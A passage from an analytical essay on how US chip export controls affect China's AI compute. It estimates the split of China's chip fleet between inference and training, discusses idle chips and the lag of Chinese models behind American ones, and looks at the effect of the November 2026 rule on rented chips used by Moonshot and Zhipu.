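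One training run of K3's size would use less than 3 percent of a million Ascends, while a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take more than half of them for three months. By Cunningham's figures, the full million would not be enough to handle June's traffic. Chinese chips can therefore support development at the scale of today's Chinese models but not at the frontier scale, and in both cases there are too few for deployment.

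### How the Chinese fleet divides between the two kinds of work

ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China uses for inference by adding up the computing work done for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance. It concluded that this work would keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Because operators need spare capacity for peaks and have quiet hours at night, ChinaTalk assumed 55 percent utilization and arrived at 431,000 H100-equivalents.

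For training, ChinaTalk started from the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half, because it suspects that Chinese companies understate their computing power. It then estimated that the training runs of five large companies, ten middle-sized ones and several state bodies take a total of 298 million H100-hours a year. That requires about 128,000 H100s, assuming that training chips run about four months a year at 80 percent utilization.

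Inference therefore takes about 77 percent of the two fleets' combined chips, which fits Heim and Huang's range of 60 to 80 percent. The split is sensitive to the assumed idle time, since 43,000 training chips would be enough if they ran all year. The estimate also includes only about 50 million H100-hours for research and experiments, which looks low for a country with so many developers.

ChinaTalk suggested that China may have ample computing power for inference but too few of its best chips to train new models quickly. The rationing since then is evidence against the claim about inference. 虎嗅 reports that the country's daily token count almost quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026. If the inference fleet had to grow at the same rate, it would have needed 1.7 million H100-equivalents by June, or about 1.9 million with the training fleet included. ChinaTalk's separate count of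 China's chip supply is about 2.7 million. More efficient software would reduce the need, but inference capacity that looked ample at the end of 2025 could have become tight within six months.

Much of China's AI chip fleet may also sit idle. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) cited media reports that up to 80 percent of the country's AI chips might be unused, partly because state-owned companies had built data centres and run them badly. The article suggests, on weak evidence, that the controls led some of these companies to buy chips for political reasons. ChinaTalk assumes that 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, with a range of 10 to 30 percent. The total is 5.6 million H100-equivalents if 10 percent are working and 1.9 million if 30 percent are.

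Idle chips and rationing can coexist if the idle chips are in the wrong places. A state-owned data centre with a few hundred older chips and an unreliable network would not help Moonshot much. This weakens the claim that export controls alone are slowing deployment, because better management would put some of those chips to work. It also weakens Somala's idea that China's scattered chips would become a major source of inference.

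### How far Chinese models trail American ones

If the controls mainly slowed development, the gap between Chinese and American models should have grown as American companies installed Blackwell chips. According to Rhodium Group, US officials believed in early 2025 that the effect of the controls would become more visible as Blackwells spread through data centres outside China, where they would be the main platform by 2026.

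On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Most estimates up to October 2026 show the gap narrowing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from between 10 and 15 percent over the previous year to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best models had closed almost completely, and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent.

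Percentages and months are hard to compare, but a gap of 5 or 6 percent can mean a lag of several months. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open models, many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. The best models scored roughly 150 at the time, so 8 points is about 5 percent. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier was probably moving faster than its average in early 2026, which would explain the shorter lag.

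The longer estimates come from tests that developers cannot prepare for. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind. A participant in an online discussion of the result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, noted that the model did worse on tests that only the US government could run. DeepSeek may have tuned its model for public benchmarks, or the evaluators may have favoured American models. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open models only four months behind (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

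Contrary to the prediction, the distance did not grow in the first ten months of 2026, even though services were short of chips. This also somewhat weakens the shared-pool argument, though a shortage that began in January would take time to affect new models.

The controls may be slowing development even if the lag is steady, because Chinese companies might have caught up without them. Heim and Huang point out that American companies keep some of their best models private, so comparisons of public models understate the lead. Chinese developers can also stay close by learning from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, researchers and data and those that come from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. That mixture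 could change a lot while the lag stayed the same.

### What happened when the rented chips came under control

Until November 2026, the controls let Chinese companies rent Blackwells in other countries, which was one of the best routes to development. Graylin and colleagues found that frontier training in China still relied largely on these chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that foreign Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot's success with K3 therefore does not show that it could have developed the model on chips in China.

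Early reports suggest that companies cannot quickly replace the rented chips restricted by the rule of 19 November, which would mean that the controls can hold back single training runs. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 might then not appear until the middle of 2027, and computing power inside China could not make up the difference, according to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind.

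These are forecasts, and chips are only part of the cause. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies were also clamping down on distillation. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. According to 陳, one person told Reuters that better protection against distillation was part of the reason. The chip rule took effect too late in November to explain most of that delay, though it could push the release into 2027.

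Moonshot is looking for replacements. According to 陳, it has rented more computing power in Europe, plans to discuss training on Chinese chips and has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It has also reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia. Existing data centres have a grace period, so it will not be clear from the delays how much the rule matters until some time in 2027.

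If Moonshot moves its training to chips in China, it will have to compete with other buyers for them or use chips that now serve its customers. DeepSeek alone wants about six times as many Ascend 950DTs as a run of K3's size needs, and Moonshot was already turning new subscribers away in July.
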